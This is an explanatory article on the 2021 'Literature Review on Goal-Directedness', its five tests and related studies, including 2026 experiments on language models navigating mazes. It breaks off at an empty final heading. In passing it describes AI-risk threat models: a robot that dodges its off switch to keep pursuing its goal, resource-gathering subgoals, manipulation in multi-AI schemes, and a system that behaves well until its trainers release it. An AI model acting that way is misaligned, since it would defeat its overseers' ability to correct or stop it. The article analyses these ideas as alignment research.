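# The 2021 "Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" and Its Five Tests for a Definition

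## Why the review was written and how it derived its tests

Goal-directedness is the property of pursuing a goal. People ascribe it to one another, to animals, to chess programs and sometimes to thermostats, but they disagree about which things have it. The disagreement matters in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it, because many of its arguments assume a system that has a goal. On 18 January 2021, Adam Shimi, Michele Campolo and Joe Collman published "Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" on the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, two linked websites where much of this research first appears. They gathered what philosophers, neuroscientists and AI safety researchers had written about pursuing goals, drew from it five tests for a definition, and applied them to four proposed definitions.

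### Why arguments about AI risk speak of goals

The review grew out of a series of posts by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. The first, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), presents a common worry as the Misspecified Goal argument. A very intelligent AI system will be able to make long-term plans to achieve its goals. If its builders got those goals even slightly wrong, the best plan for achieving the goals may be terrible for people, and the system ends up working against them.

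Having a goal can lead a robot to avoid being switched off. Suppose a robot is fetching coffee and someone is walking towards its off switch. The robot's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. LessWrong's reference page *Goal-Directedness* writes the simplest kind as a function from states to actions. A *utility function* represents preferences by assigning a number to each state of the world, or each history of states, such as 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it doesn't. *Expected utility maximization* means choosing the action whose possible outcomes have the highest probability-weighted utility. If the person has a 50% chance of switching the robot off before it delivers on the direct route, and a detour cuts this to 10%, the direct route has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the detour 0.9. A maximizer therefore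 takes the detour because staying switched on helps it deliver the coffee, even though its utility function places no value on survival itself.

A second robot follows a fixed rule of turning right if someone approaches from the left. In this corridor it does exactly what the first robot does, but we have no reason to expect it to dodge a person who approaches from behind. The prediction that an AI will resist shutdown in new situations depends on the AI being like the first robot.

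In the comments, Shah accepted the argument from the point where an AI has goals, but doubted the earlier step from intelligence to having goals. A commenter offered a version that avoids this step. They argued that some people pursue goals and will be tempted to build artificial agents that pursue goals better than they can, and that their rivals will then have to build such agents too. If nobody knows by then how to specify the goals correctly, the wrong goals will determine the future. Shah thought this was a good argument but that it left more room for solutions, since it depends on what people choose to build, and they might find something else that serves them just as well.

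All of this requires a way to tell goal-directed systems from others, and Shah had only intuitions to offer. An agent that searches over its possible actions and picks the one that scores best on some measure of goodness usually seems goal-directed, but Shah gave an exception, an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter "A". Search isn't necessary either, since many people pursue goals without having a goal built into the brain that they use to choose actions. Shah thought "human well-being" should count as a goal and "follow this particular policy" should not, but did not know how to draw that line in theory. Katja Grace (2021), who disputed some of Shah's conclusions, took "goal-directed" to mean roughly whatever seems goal-directed to us, which includes behaving similarly across situations and accruing resources, and excludes moving about aimlessly, even if the exact sequence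 of movements could be called the goal.

The looseness became a problem in Shah's next post, where he argued that expected utility maximization does not imply goal-directedness, because any behavior maximizes some utility function. That argument depends on examples of behavior that is not goal-directed, which Shah identified by intuition alone.

Shah had also noticed that the intuition can mean two different things. When people say that a system is trying to win, they may mean that they know so little about it that a goal is the best model they have. Or they may be stating a fact about the system, which is that assuming it has a goal yields accurate and precise predictions of its behavior in new situations. Shah found the risk argument a lot weaker on the first reading, and rightly, since not knowing how a machine works is a poor reason to predict that it will seize resources.

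Two months before the review came out, Adam Shimi (2020) argued for clarifying the concept in *Why You Should Care About Goal-Directedness*. Shimi called this "deconfusion", a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for making a concept clear enough that people can discuss it without accidentally talking nonsense. The result could be a mathematical definition, a list of agreed examples at different levels of goal-directedness, or a list of properties with their links to the intuitions. The review delivered something closer to the last of these.

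Shimi expected every approach to alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people want, to benefit from understanding goal-directedness. People who monitor an AI during training would know better what to look for. In schemes that split a question among several AI systems, for instance, one system might manipulate the final answer. Manipulation probably requires long-term plans towards a goal, so a check for goals would also be a check for manipulation. Researchers who try to teach machines human values as utility functions would learn which utility functions resemble goals. Shimi admitted that some of the other links were less direct. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) had the same basic motive in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, where they justify their formal measure by calling goal-directedness a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI.

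### Behavior and mechanism

The two coffee robots also illustrate the difference between two kinds of definition. A *behavioral definition* depends only on what a system does or would do, while a *structural definition* depends on the mechanism inside the system, such as planning or search. Mark Xu (2021), in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, illustrates the difference with honesty. People are behaviorally honest if they tend to tell the truth, and mechanistically honest (Xu's word for structural) if they value telling the truth. A shopkeeper who never lies, but only because lying is bad for trade, is behaviorally honest but not mechanistically honest.

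Xu's other example is a program that solves mazes. It may use good rules of thumb or search the paths systematically, and its behavior may not show which. Shimi objected in the comments that two such programs would behave differently on some maze, even if they behave alike on every maze tried so far. If a behavioral definition covers everything a system would do in every possible situation, a difference in mechanism that never affects behavior hardly matters. But nobody observes every possible situation, and looking inside a system is one way to guess at behavior that nobody has seen yet.

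Xu conjectured that the two kinds of definition would mostly agree, because with complicated enough goals and diverse enough environments, a system that acts as if it had a goal would also contain a goal and a process that optimizes for it. Xu left open whether a collection of rules of thumb could produce the same behavior. The split between the two kinds of definition continued after both posts. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes the research on AI agents as largely behavioral, examines the assumptions behind both approaches, and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively.

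### From intuitions to tests

Shimi, Campolo and Collman took both kinds of definition into account. They read the alignment literature, a survey of neuroscience on goals and habits, and *The Intentional Stance* (1987) by the philosopher Daniel Dennett. The intentional stance is Dennett's strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Five topics came up repeatedly. For each one, they set out the intuitions and objections they had found, then condensed them into a test that a proposed definition can fail.

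They justified this approach with a suggestion from Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of alignment, that intuitions do for philosophy what experimental data do for science. On this view, a theory should mostly agree with intuitions in simple, obvious cases, and it may contradict one only if it has solid support from most of the others. The authors assumed very little about the form of the answer, only that there are different levels of goal-directedness and that some may not be comparable with each other.

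The five tests are these:

- **What goals are:** the possible goals cannot be the set of all utility functions; they must be a narrower set, or something else altogether.
- **Explainability:** the definition must come with a way to explain systems by their goals, and the more goal-directed a system is, the better this must predict it compared with a purely mechanical explanation.
- **Generalization:** the more goal-directed a system is, the more it adapts its behavior to changes in its environment.
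- **Far-sightedness:** the more goal-directed a system is, the longer the timescale of the goals it considers.
- **Competence:** goal-directedness requires only a minimum of *ideal accomplishment* (how far a system is able to achieve its goal, across many contexts), but *efficiency* (how fast or how directly it moves towards the goal) must rise with it.

Put like this, the tests look like requirements, and readers took them that way. Shah summarized the review for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, and introduced the five as properties that should be true of a goal-directed system. Shimi asked for a correction, because the authors had extracted the tests from the literature so that anyone who defines goal-directedness would have to discuss them, and had not said that the tests were fundamental or even that they should hold. Shah changed the sentence to say that the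 literature has identified these concepts as properties of goal-directed systems. Xu had meanwhile borrowed Shah's five-line summary, and Shimi gave Xu much the same correction.

Kosoy's comparison brings out a weakness in the intuitions as data. A physicist would not count readings as independent if the instruments had been adjusting to one another for years. The review found real agreement among alignment researchers, but they belong to a small circle whose members read each other's posts. Shah, Kosoy, Richard Ngo and Evan Hubinger wrote a good part of the alignment literature that the review covers, and all four gave feedback on its drafts.

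### Why not "optimization" or "agency"

The authors could have borrowed an established concept instead, and optimization is the obvious candidate. It has at least two meanings. One is *internal search*, in which a system compares possible options internally and picks the best by some objective. Ngo, and Hubinger with several co-authors, base their structural accounts of goal-directed systems on internal search, and Ngo adds further conditions, such as self-awareness. On that view, goal-directed systems are only some of the systems that search internally.

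Dennett accepts a thermostat as an intentional system, since one can say that it desires a room at 20 degrees, believes that the room is colder than that, and therefore turns on the heating. Yet the thermostat compares no options. A switch just closes when the temperature drops. Anyone who makes internal search a condition of goal-directedness therefore has to exclude the half of the literature that follows Dennett, and the authors were not willing to do that in a review.

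The other meaning comes from Alex Flint, who defines an optimizing system from the outside, as one that robustly pushes its state into a small set of target states. Flint counted goal-directed agents as optimizing systems. "Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" disagrees, because an optimizing system succeeds by definition, while a goal-directed system can fail, like a bad chess player who tries to win and loses. Optimizing systems aren't always goal-directed either. A growing tree and a computer that approximates the square root of 2 step by step both fit Flint's definition, but neither comes near to satisfying all five tests. This comparison relies on the tests themselves, so someone who denies that a system can pursue a goal incompetently has no reason yet to give up Flint's view.

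Agency is difficult to use as a concept because different fields mean different things by it. *Defining Agency* (2009), by Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde, requires an agent to distinguish itself from its surroundings as an individual, to actively regulate its exchange with them, and to do so according to a norm by which it can succeed or fail. The norm has to come from the system itself. A very simple organism that maintains itself qualifies, but a person's involuntary tremor does not, because there is nothing for it to succeed at. A system that only optimizes a function someone else chose does not qualify either. This makes the concept awkward for AI safety, where one of the central worries is a machine that optimizes the function its builders gave it.

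Ngo uses "agency" and "goal-directedness" interchangeably. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook describes several types of agent and calls only some of them goal-based. "Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" concludes that agency and goal-directedness overlap considerably, and that goal-directedness is more tractable for now.

### The dispute over method

Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI safety researcher who had read a draft, was not convinced that criteria for a definition should come from what people seem to be saying. In a comment under the review, Kokotajlo proposed looking for a definition on which the standard arguments about AI risk make sense. If there is none, Kokotajlo argued, the arguments are wrong, which would be good news. Kokotajlo also asked why the review had passed over the obvious definition, that a system is goal-directed if it is relevantly similar to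 one that explicitly represents some future state of the world, considers a range of plans for bringing it about, and follows the one that looks most effective. To decide which similarities are relevant, people have to ask what they want the concept for.

Shah leaned the same way. Shah thought the five criteria might be useful for finding definitions, but would choose whichever definition made the AI risk argument work best.

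Shimi shared the aim but doubted the approach, because it seemed extremely hard to prove that no property at all could make the risk arguments work. People who invoke goal-directedness seem to mean a cluster of similar concepts, so it seemed more feasible to formalize that cluster first and then check the arguments against the result. If the arguments failed there, Shimi would take this as strong evidence that they fail in general. Shimi acknowledged that this was a bet that the arguments would fare the same with this cluster as with any other definition, and guessed that they would hold up.

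Kokotajlo answered that the failure of one concept would be some evidence, but that somebody would still have to try hard to find a concept that makes the arguments work. This seems right, since the review chose topics because they recur in the literature, which does not guarantee that any risk argument depends on them. Shah had already raised this doubt after reading a draft, saying that explainability might describe well what people mean by goals and still reveal little about AI risk.

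The next day Shimi published a longer defence, which describes trying what Shimi called the backward approach, working from the risk arguments to the definition. Shimi started with Stephen Omohundro's argument that systems with very different goals will share certain subgoals, such as improving themselves and becoming more rational. Each time Shimi looked for the feature of goal-directedness that this argument relies on, the answer was that a goal-directed system tries to get better at achieving its goal. That is more or less the intuition the definition was supposed to clarify, so the approach was circular. Shimi therefore preferred to propose a definition, test it against the intuitions, and only then test it against the risk arguments.

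Ngo replied that the two approaches were hardly distinct, because anyone who works forward from intuitions has to choose which ones to use, and intuitions about superintelligent machines already contain much of what the risk arguments are about. Ngo also saw no reason to think a fundamental property defines agency, any more than one defines tables or democracy. Ngo thought it better to treat agency as a loose cluster of traits and ask which are useful to include. Ngo's plan was to work out what kind of thinking would make an AI dangerous, pick out the traits that add a lot of danger and little capability, and design training that prevents those traits from arising.

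Shimi agreed and immediately dropped the distinction between forward and backward. Kokotajlo still worried that the intuitions might rule out a serviceable definition, and Shimi conceded that a definition may discard some intuitions if it works in the risk arguments. So even in Shimi's view, failing one of the five tests does not rule out a proposal.

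## What counts as a goal, and when goals explain behavior

A utility function is the obvious candidate for a goal, and a well-known argument supports it. Richard Ngo gives the example of a traveller who always prefers the next city to the current one, and so pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley, and $50 to go back to San Francisco. The traveller has spent $150 to end up where they began. *Coherence arguments* generalize from cases like this to conclude that anyone whose preferences don't fit expected utility maximization can end up giving away things they value for nothing. A superintelligent AI would presumably avoid such losses, so it would maximize the expected value of some utility function, and that function would be its goal.

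In December 2018, Rohin Shah published the objection that led the review to reject this answer.

### Why any behavior maximizes some utility function

Any system, however aimless, perfectly maximizes some utility function. One such function assigns 1 to every step where the system does what its policy prescribes, given everything that has happened so far, and 0 to every other step. The system scores 1 at every step, which is the highest score possible. If a run can end early, the system might score more by deviating once to prolong it, so the function must assign 0 to every step after the first deviation. Where chance plays no part, a simpler function can assign 1 to the exact history that occurred and 0 to every other history.

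The traveller may not be wasting money either. If their preferences concern whole journeys instead of single cities, perhaps they just like going round in a circle.

Suppose a robot on a row of 16 squares makes 20 moves, each left or right, in no pattern. A utility function can make this run optimal by assigning it 1 and every other possible run 0. Specifying that function takes about 20 bits, as many as writing down the run itself, because there are 2^20 (about a million) possible runs. Specifying the goal "reach square 9" takes only 4 bits, because there are 16 squares. We also can't write the 20-bit function until the run is over, and we can't use it to predict move 21.

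Shah's example was a robot that just twitches. It perfectly maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches, but we have no reason to expect it to gather resources or resist being switched off. A robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might well do both. So we can't predict anything about an AI's behavior just from knowing that it maximizes expected utility. Anyone who expects AI to be goal-directed needs a further reason, such as that people want to build it that way.

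Grace (2021) replied in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* that coherence arguments can make some behaviors more likely without ruling any out, because they also apply to the preferences inside a system. For example, an assistant program that wastes money because it weighs its preferences inconsistently has a reason to change, even if an observer could find a utility function that fits all its purchases.

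### Attempts to narrow the set

One fix is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, so that the traveller's circle counts as wasteful again. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* uses this approach to prove a nontrivial result, placing value only on the final state. The proof fails when the system is uncertain which state it is in, as any real system would be.

Ngo found two more problems with this repair. It excludes ordinary goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads every year for the next thousand years, because you can't tell from a snapshot of the world whether this has happened. It also allows a utility function that rates all states equally, which makes any behavior optimal again. We could keep only utility functions about features of the world that people find important, but Ngo thought we might as well then speak of goal-directedness,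 which is at least openly subjective.

The review puts more weight on simplicity. Shah expected a system with a utility function explicitly written out inside it to be goal-directed most of the time, because people can only write out fairly simple functions. A simplicity requirement would exclude the 20-bit function for a patternless run, or at least its equivalent for a run of a million moves. But simplicity doesn't match intuitions about goals very well. "Always step left" takes about one bit in the robot's corridor, and Shah's "pick actions that start with the letter A" isn't much longer, yet neither seems like a goal. Human well-being does seem like one, though nobody has managed to state it briefly. Explicit representation is also a difficult test to apply, because nobody can say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly.

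Hoagy, a LessWrong author, proposed a condition on the class of utility functions that we are willing to ascribe to a system. For every function in the class, the system's available actions must systematically change its expected utility. According to the review, this captures the intuition that a goal-directed system has to push towards what it wants, whereas the twitching robot has maximal utility from the start. Whether a class passes depends on the actions as well as the functions. A rock has virtually no actions, so calling it a utility maximizer doesn't help us predict anything. Hoagy imagined someone who cares only about the denominator of their bank balance, written as a fraction in lowest terms. Knowing this goal barely helps us predict how they will earn and spend, but it helps a lot if their only choices are lotteries that multiply the balance by various fractions.

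Hoagy presented the condition as necessary but not sufficient, and Shah's construction confirms that it is not sufficient. A class can contain one exact-history function for each possible run of the robot. For each function, the first wrong move cuts the available utility from 1 to 0, so the actions matter a great deal. Yet whatever the robot does is optimal under some function in the class. Hoagy also left open why a real decision maker should have a utility function from the class we picked.

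Ngo's alternative replaces utility functions over states of the world with goals built from the system's own concepts. These may refer to outcomes, rules of conduct or the system's thoughts. An attraction of this view is that it suggests how goals could carry over to new settings. A system that has learned to value certain objects in a simulation may value their real-world counterparts because it applies the same concept to both. Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have shown that roughly similar goals can work in practice. They expressed goals as logical relations in a planning language, and their program inferred a system's goals from its behavior better than a standard method did. Its inferences were much like those of people who watched the same behavior.

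In that experiment, though, the researchers supplied the concepts. To apply Ngo's proposal to a trained neural network, we would first have to decide what a concept is, and then find the network's concepts inside it. Ngo's view also counts rules of conduct as goals, so a system with the concept of the letter "A" could have the goal that Shah wanted to exclude.

If some behavior isn't goal-directed, Shah's proof shows that the possible goals cannot include every utility function. The review's test is limited to that claim and leaves open which repair to choose.

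### Dennett's three stances

The explainability test addresses the same problem by having us call a system goal-directed only when a goal explains it better than its mechanism does. It then doesn't matter that every system fits some utility function. This idea comes from Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three strategies people use to predict things.

We take the *physical stance* when we predict a system's behavior from what it is made of and the laws of nature. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. We take the *design stance* when we ignore the materials and assume that the system will do what it is designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The design stance fails when the clock can't work as designed, so we have to go back to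 physics to predict what a clock full of liquid helium will do.

To take the intentional stance toward a system, we work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and then predict that it will act rationally to get what it wants in light of what it believes. We might say, for example, that a chess computer won't take your knight because it knows it would lose a rook. Dennett applies the strategy to clams and even to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants the best way to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into second best.

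Dennett holds that a system really does have beliefs if taking the intentional stance lets us make many reliable predictions about its behavior. The review extends this to goals. But the stance also predicts the behavior of a lectern, if we suppose that it wants to stay exactly where it is. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* recounts his answer, which is that physics predicts the lectern just as well, so only systems that require the intentional stance count. One objection is that a sufficiently clever Martian scientist might not require the stance for people either, in which case whether we have beliefs would depend on who is looking. Dennett holds that beliefs are objective, but that one can discern them only by taking the stance and seeing how well it predicts.

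In *Life 3.0*, the physicist Max Tegmark defines goal-oriented behavior as "behavior more easily explained via its effects than via its cause". When a soccer player scores, the ball's path is explained most simply by Newton's laws, but the player's run is easier to explain by her aim of scoring for her team. Tegmark doesn't define "cause" or "effects", and the review interprets "cause" as the mechanism and "effects" as the end result.

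### What "better explained" means

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (2019), Ronny Fernandez used this idea to answer Shah. Fernandez distinguished two ways an explanation by goals can be better. It can take less computation. We could predict a chess program's moves by working through its source code on paper, but we do much better in the time available by asking what we would play if we wanted to win. An explanation by goals can also be shorter. To predict the twitching robot, we could send someone a program that prints "twitch" over and over. We could instead send one that contains a model of the world, works out the consequences of every possible movement, and picks the movement that scores highest on a utility function that rewards whatever the robot does. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so the robot isn't goal-directed.

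Both standards are partly subjective, because what takes little effort depends on the observer's abilities and what is short depends on the programming language. Fernandez pointed out that the lengths of a system's descriptions in two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, whatever the system. That difference matters little for long observations, but for a run of 20 moves it could easily be larger than everything we are trying to measure.

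### Agents and devices in a grid world

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the comparison into a calculation. They leave out the design stance and compare two kinds of description. A *device* is a system described by a rule that gives the probability of its next action directly from what it has seen and done. An *agent* is a system described by the function it optimizes. The distinction is about how we describe the system, not how it works inside, so a purely reactive system can count as an agent. Their example is the part of the Go program AlphaGo that proposes moves. It plays well even without search, and "it wants to win" is a far simpler description than its huge list of numerical weights. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating when it's cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

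The calculation works as follows. Give each possible device a prior weight, multiply this by the probability that the device would have produced the observed actions, and add up the results. The sum, M_d, is the probability of the actions if the system is a device. Do the same over all possible agents to get M_g. The authors give the two categories equal prior probabilities of one half, so Bayes' rule reduces to

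P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d).

This disposes of Shah's construction. In the general version of the method, a goal that takes *n* bits to state gets a prior weight of 2^−n, so the exact-history goal for the robot's 20 patternless moves has a weight of 2^−20. It predicts the run with certainty, so it contributes 2^−20 to the sum, which is also the probability that 20 coin tosses would give the same run. Suppose instead that the robot walks straight from square 1 to square 9, which takes eight moves. "Reach square 9" has a weight of 1/16 and predicts all eight moves, while coin tosses would produce them with a probability of 1/256. This goal therefore explains the run better than coin tosses do. "Always step right" would do at least as well, but it would fail if we put the robot on square 16 and it walked left.

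In their experiments, Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle around a small grid with walls and four colored balloons. A device could respond only to what was in the cell in front of it (a wall, nothing, or one of the balloons) and which way it had last moved. That makes 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4^24 deterministic devices, about 280 trillion, and they also allowed for random errors. An agent had one of only four goals, to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. They worked out the best moves towards each balloon from every square, and assumed that an agent picks a best move with some fixed probability and otherwise errs. They averaged over all possible error rates.

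The results are negative log likelihoods (minus the natural logarithm of M_d or M_g). A lower number means a better explanation. The odds in the last column follow from the difference between the two numbers.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Hundreds of millions to 1 for a device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for an agent |
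| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for a device |

For the straight route, the gap is 18.16 − 11.31 = 6.85, and e^6.85 is about 940.

These verdicts match most people's intuitions and show that a system can take a clumsy route and still count as an agent. But the clumsy route gets much higher odds than the straight one. The odds measure how sure an observer should be that the system is an agent, and a longer run can supply more evidence even if each step is less purposeful. The review's test requires the advantage of explaining behavior by goals to grow with goal-directedness, so these odds can't measure that advantage without some correction for the length and difficulty of the run.

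The random run shows another limit of the method. Giving each of the four directions a probability of one quarter would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, which is better than either the devices or the agents. Neither description explains anything here, but the method allows only those two, so it gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device.

The results also depend on which goals the agents could have. In one run the triangle set off towards one balloon and then changed course for another. Agents with a fixed goal scored 92.14 against 64.49 for devices, and lower is better, so the run looked mechanical. When agents could occasionally switch goals, their score fell to 30.30. In another run the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and the calculation strongly favored a device. Avoiding walls was not among the four possible goals, so the experiment never compared the mechanical explanation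 with one the authors say may be tempting, that the triangle wants to avoid walls.

Widening the set of devices to include every possible program also causes a problem, because some of those programs work out what an agent with a given goal would do. The agent description's advantage over the device description can then never exceed the length of such a program. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing devices for computing time as well as length. But their scheme doesn't penalize agents for the time they spend planning, so everything may then look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. They present their probabilities as subjective, and had not yet compared them with human judgments.

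### Whether explainability bears on AI risk

Shah had considered a definition like Fernandez's before and thought it "proves too much" as an argument for AI risk. For many people without technical training, the best available model of a laptop is that it pursues some goal. Several of Shah's relatives talk about their laptops that way, but that is no reason to worry that the laptops will take over the world.

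The examples in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* show how such a model loses its appeal as people learn more. People once explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods. OpenAI Five, a system that plays a video game, may seem to be trying to win, but once we know that it learned by playing against copies of itself, we can predict that it will probably do badly against tactics its copies never used. Shah expected the same of any AI that people build, because its builders will know enough about it to improve on the simple model of an agent with a goal. This is a problem for the explainability test, because explanation by goals loses its advantage over explanation by mechanism as the builders learn more, even though the system itself hasn't changed.

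Fernandez's shortest-program definition avoids the problem in the laptop example because it doesn't depend on what Shah's relatives know. But a commenter under Fernandez's post pointed out that it would do little to help us judge a proposed AI design. To find out whether the design is best modelled as a utility maximizer, we would have to work out how it behaves, and if we can do that, we can check directly whether it would deceive us. According to another reply, the definition should cover mice, which are goal-directed and harmless, and danger grows with how powerful an optimizer the system is under our best model of it.

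"Literature Review on Goal-Directedness" answers Shah's doubt that explainability reveals much about AI risk. It argues that systems we can explain by goals behave in ways that fit basic human intuitions, so our intuitions about them should be better calibrated, and we should give more credence to risk scenarios that involve them. It adds that systems that are harder to explain may be dangerous too.

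This is a reason to trust our predictions about such systems, but it doesn't make them more alarming. Most people can predict that a chess program will try to win and, just as confidently, that it won't try to do anything else.

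## Adapting to change, looking ahead and being competent

Knowing a system's goal is most useful when the system faces a new situation, such as someone approaching the coffee robot from behind. The generalization test makes adapting to a changed environment part of goal-directedness. Psychologists have studied the same idea in animals for more than fifty years.

### Goals and habits

Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, survey this work. An animal's action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the animal wants that result when it chooses. Past rewards form a habit, which then continues whether or not the animal still wants the result. Goal-directed control takes more computation than automatic habits, but it adapts better.

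Reward devaluation experiments distinguish goal-directed behavior from habit. Experimenters train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food unpalatable, and put the rat back in front of the lever. No food arrives during this test, so the rat can't learn from it that pressing now leads to unpalatable food. A rat that presses less than before must be using what it knows about the lever and the food, while one that presses as much as before has a habit. Behavior tends to be goal-directed after moderate training and habitual after long training. Tricomi and colleagues found the same pattern in people. Volunteers with little training responded to the devaluation of a reward, while those with extensive training did not.

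A second procedure keeps the food just as attractive but breaks the link between lever and food, so that food is equally available whether or not the rat presses. A goal-directed rat then presses less. This is closer to the review's test because it changes the environment rather than the rat's desires. The difference matters for machines because an AI with a fixed goal could pass the review's test by adapting to every obstacle, even if nothing we did could make it stop wanting the result.

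Devaluation experiments are easy to misread. In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn that a weak devaluation can make goal-directed actions look like habits, because someone who still somewhat likes the food has a reason to keep working for it. Habits have also been hard to produce deliberately, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts.

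Shah's 2018 post on intuitions comes close to defining goal-directedness by adaptation. Shah suggested that for a goal-directed agent, there is some goal such that we can predict what the agent will do in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. This is more precise than saying that the agent adapts, since even a falling leaf changes course with every gust, though it has no goal.

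The review found nobody who denied that goal-directedness brings some generalization, at least in systems with some competence. Competence is needed because a driver with an old map may head purposefully to where a restaurant used to be. Hubinger and co-authors also warned that a trained system may adapt very well while pursuing a goal its trainers never intended.

### A language model in a maze

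Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tried to distinguish mistakes caused by an inaccurate picture of the environment from mistakes caused by weak pursuit of the goal. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small language model from OpenAI, a grid drawn in text and had it move one square at a time towards a goal square. The grids had 7 to 15 squares a side and ranged from open floors to mazes. The model's moves were optimal 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It made no mistakes on open floors, but a third of its moves in full mazes were wrong.

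The researchers then rotated, reflected and transposed the grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference, so the model had not merely learned to favor certain directions. But this is a mild test of adaptation, because a rotated maze is as difficult as the original.

The experiments with keys are more revealing. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal, but 75% of those went towards the key. In another layout, with two equally short routes, it picked up a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than in the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates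 keys with progress in games. If so, it resembles the overtrained rat a little, because fetching keys used to help and the model is still somewhat drawn to them when they have no use.

To find out how the model represented the maze, Arghal and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but its reconstruction of the walls was less precise. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. They conclude that many failures came from a poor internal map and not from a lack of goal-directedness.

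That figure may be too high, because with only four possible moves, a wrong map will make some of the model's errors look correct by chance. Across all moves, the reconstructed grids also explained the model's behavior less well than the real grids did (82.5% against about 87%), which the researchers attribute to blur in their reconstructions.

The researchers used other probes to look for plans. After the model had reasoned about its move, the probes predicted the next step correctly 66% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Before it had reasoned, they predicted the next five steps correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. So the model's activity contains some information about a plan, but the model may not be using it in the form that the probes read. The model's choices changed only when the researchers altered the activity in every layer of the network at once.

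*Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. The researchers studied a coding model as it wrote programs in several steps, and found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from one part of a text to another) whose output represents the next step, such as checking for palindromes. When they copied this output from a program in one language into a program in another, the model usually carried out the same step in the new language. It adapted how it pursued the same goal, as the generalization test requires. But models of this size did not reliably keep pursuing a goal when the researchers introduced unexpected obstacles.

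### Looking ahead

The far-sightedness test comes from a much narrower set of sources. Neuroscientists and Dennett allow for long-term goals but don't require them. In the alignment literature, Ngo lists sensitivity to effects over large distances and long times among the traits of a goal-directed system. Shah's examples of AI that is not goal-directed include assistants that act only on their supervisor's short-term preferences. Eric Drexler expects advanced AI to consist of many specialized services. He distinguishes these from goal-directed systems partly because each service has only enough resources to consider short-term consequences.

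The review traces this emphasis to particular risks. One is that AI systems will pursue Omohundro's shared subgoals, such as gathering resources. Suppose a machine makes one chair a day and could instead spend ten days building a second machine. Building it yields fewer chairs over 15 days (10 instead of 15) but more over 100 days (180 instead of 100). The machine has a reason to expand only if its goal covers more than the next 20 days. Another risk is deception. A system with a goal that its trainers would correct may gain by behaving well until they release it, but only if its goal covers what happens afterwards.

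These are good reasons to ask about an AI's time horizon, but they don't show that a longer horizon makes a system more goal-directed. The rat that stops pressing a lever for spoiled food is a textbook case of goal-directed behavior, and it only wanted its next bite. A grandmaster with one minute on the clock is trying to win as much as one playing a year-long game by mail. The far-sightedness test therefore looks like a test for certain kinds of danger, and the review cautions that the intuition behind it may not apply outside alignment.

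Someone who follows Kokotajlo and chooses a definition to make the risk arguments work could still keep the test. But a short-sighted AI would then count as less goal-directed by definition, when we might prefer to say that it pursues its goal fully and is safer because the goal is near-term. It might still be unsafe in some ways, since a system that will do anything to finish a task within the hour can do a lot of harm in that time.

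The test also needs to distinguish how distant a goal is from how far ahead a system plans. Arghal and colleagues hid most of the grid in fog that lifted as the model explored. GPT-5.1-Thinking, then a leading model, retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen, because its reasoning focused on its current position and ignored its past moves. The researchers suspect that it had not trained on similar problems. Its goal was many moves away, but it hardly looked beyond its next move. The test wouldn't detect this short-sightedness, because it concerns the timescale of the goal.

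### Trying and succeeding

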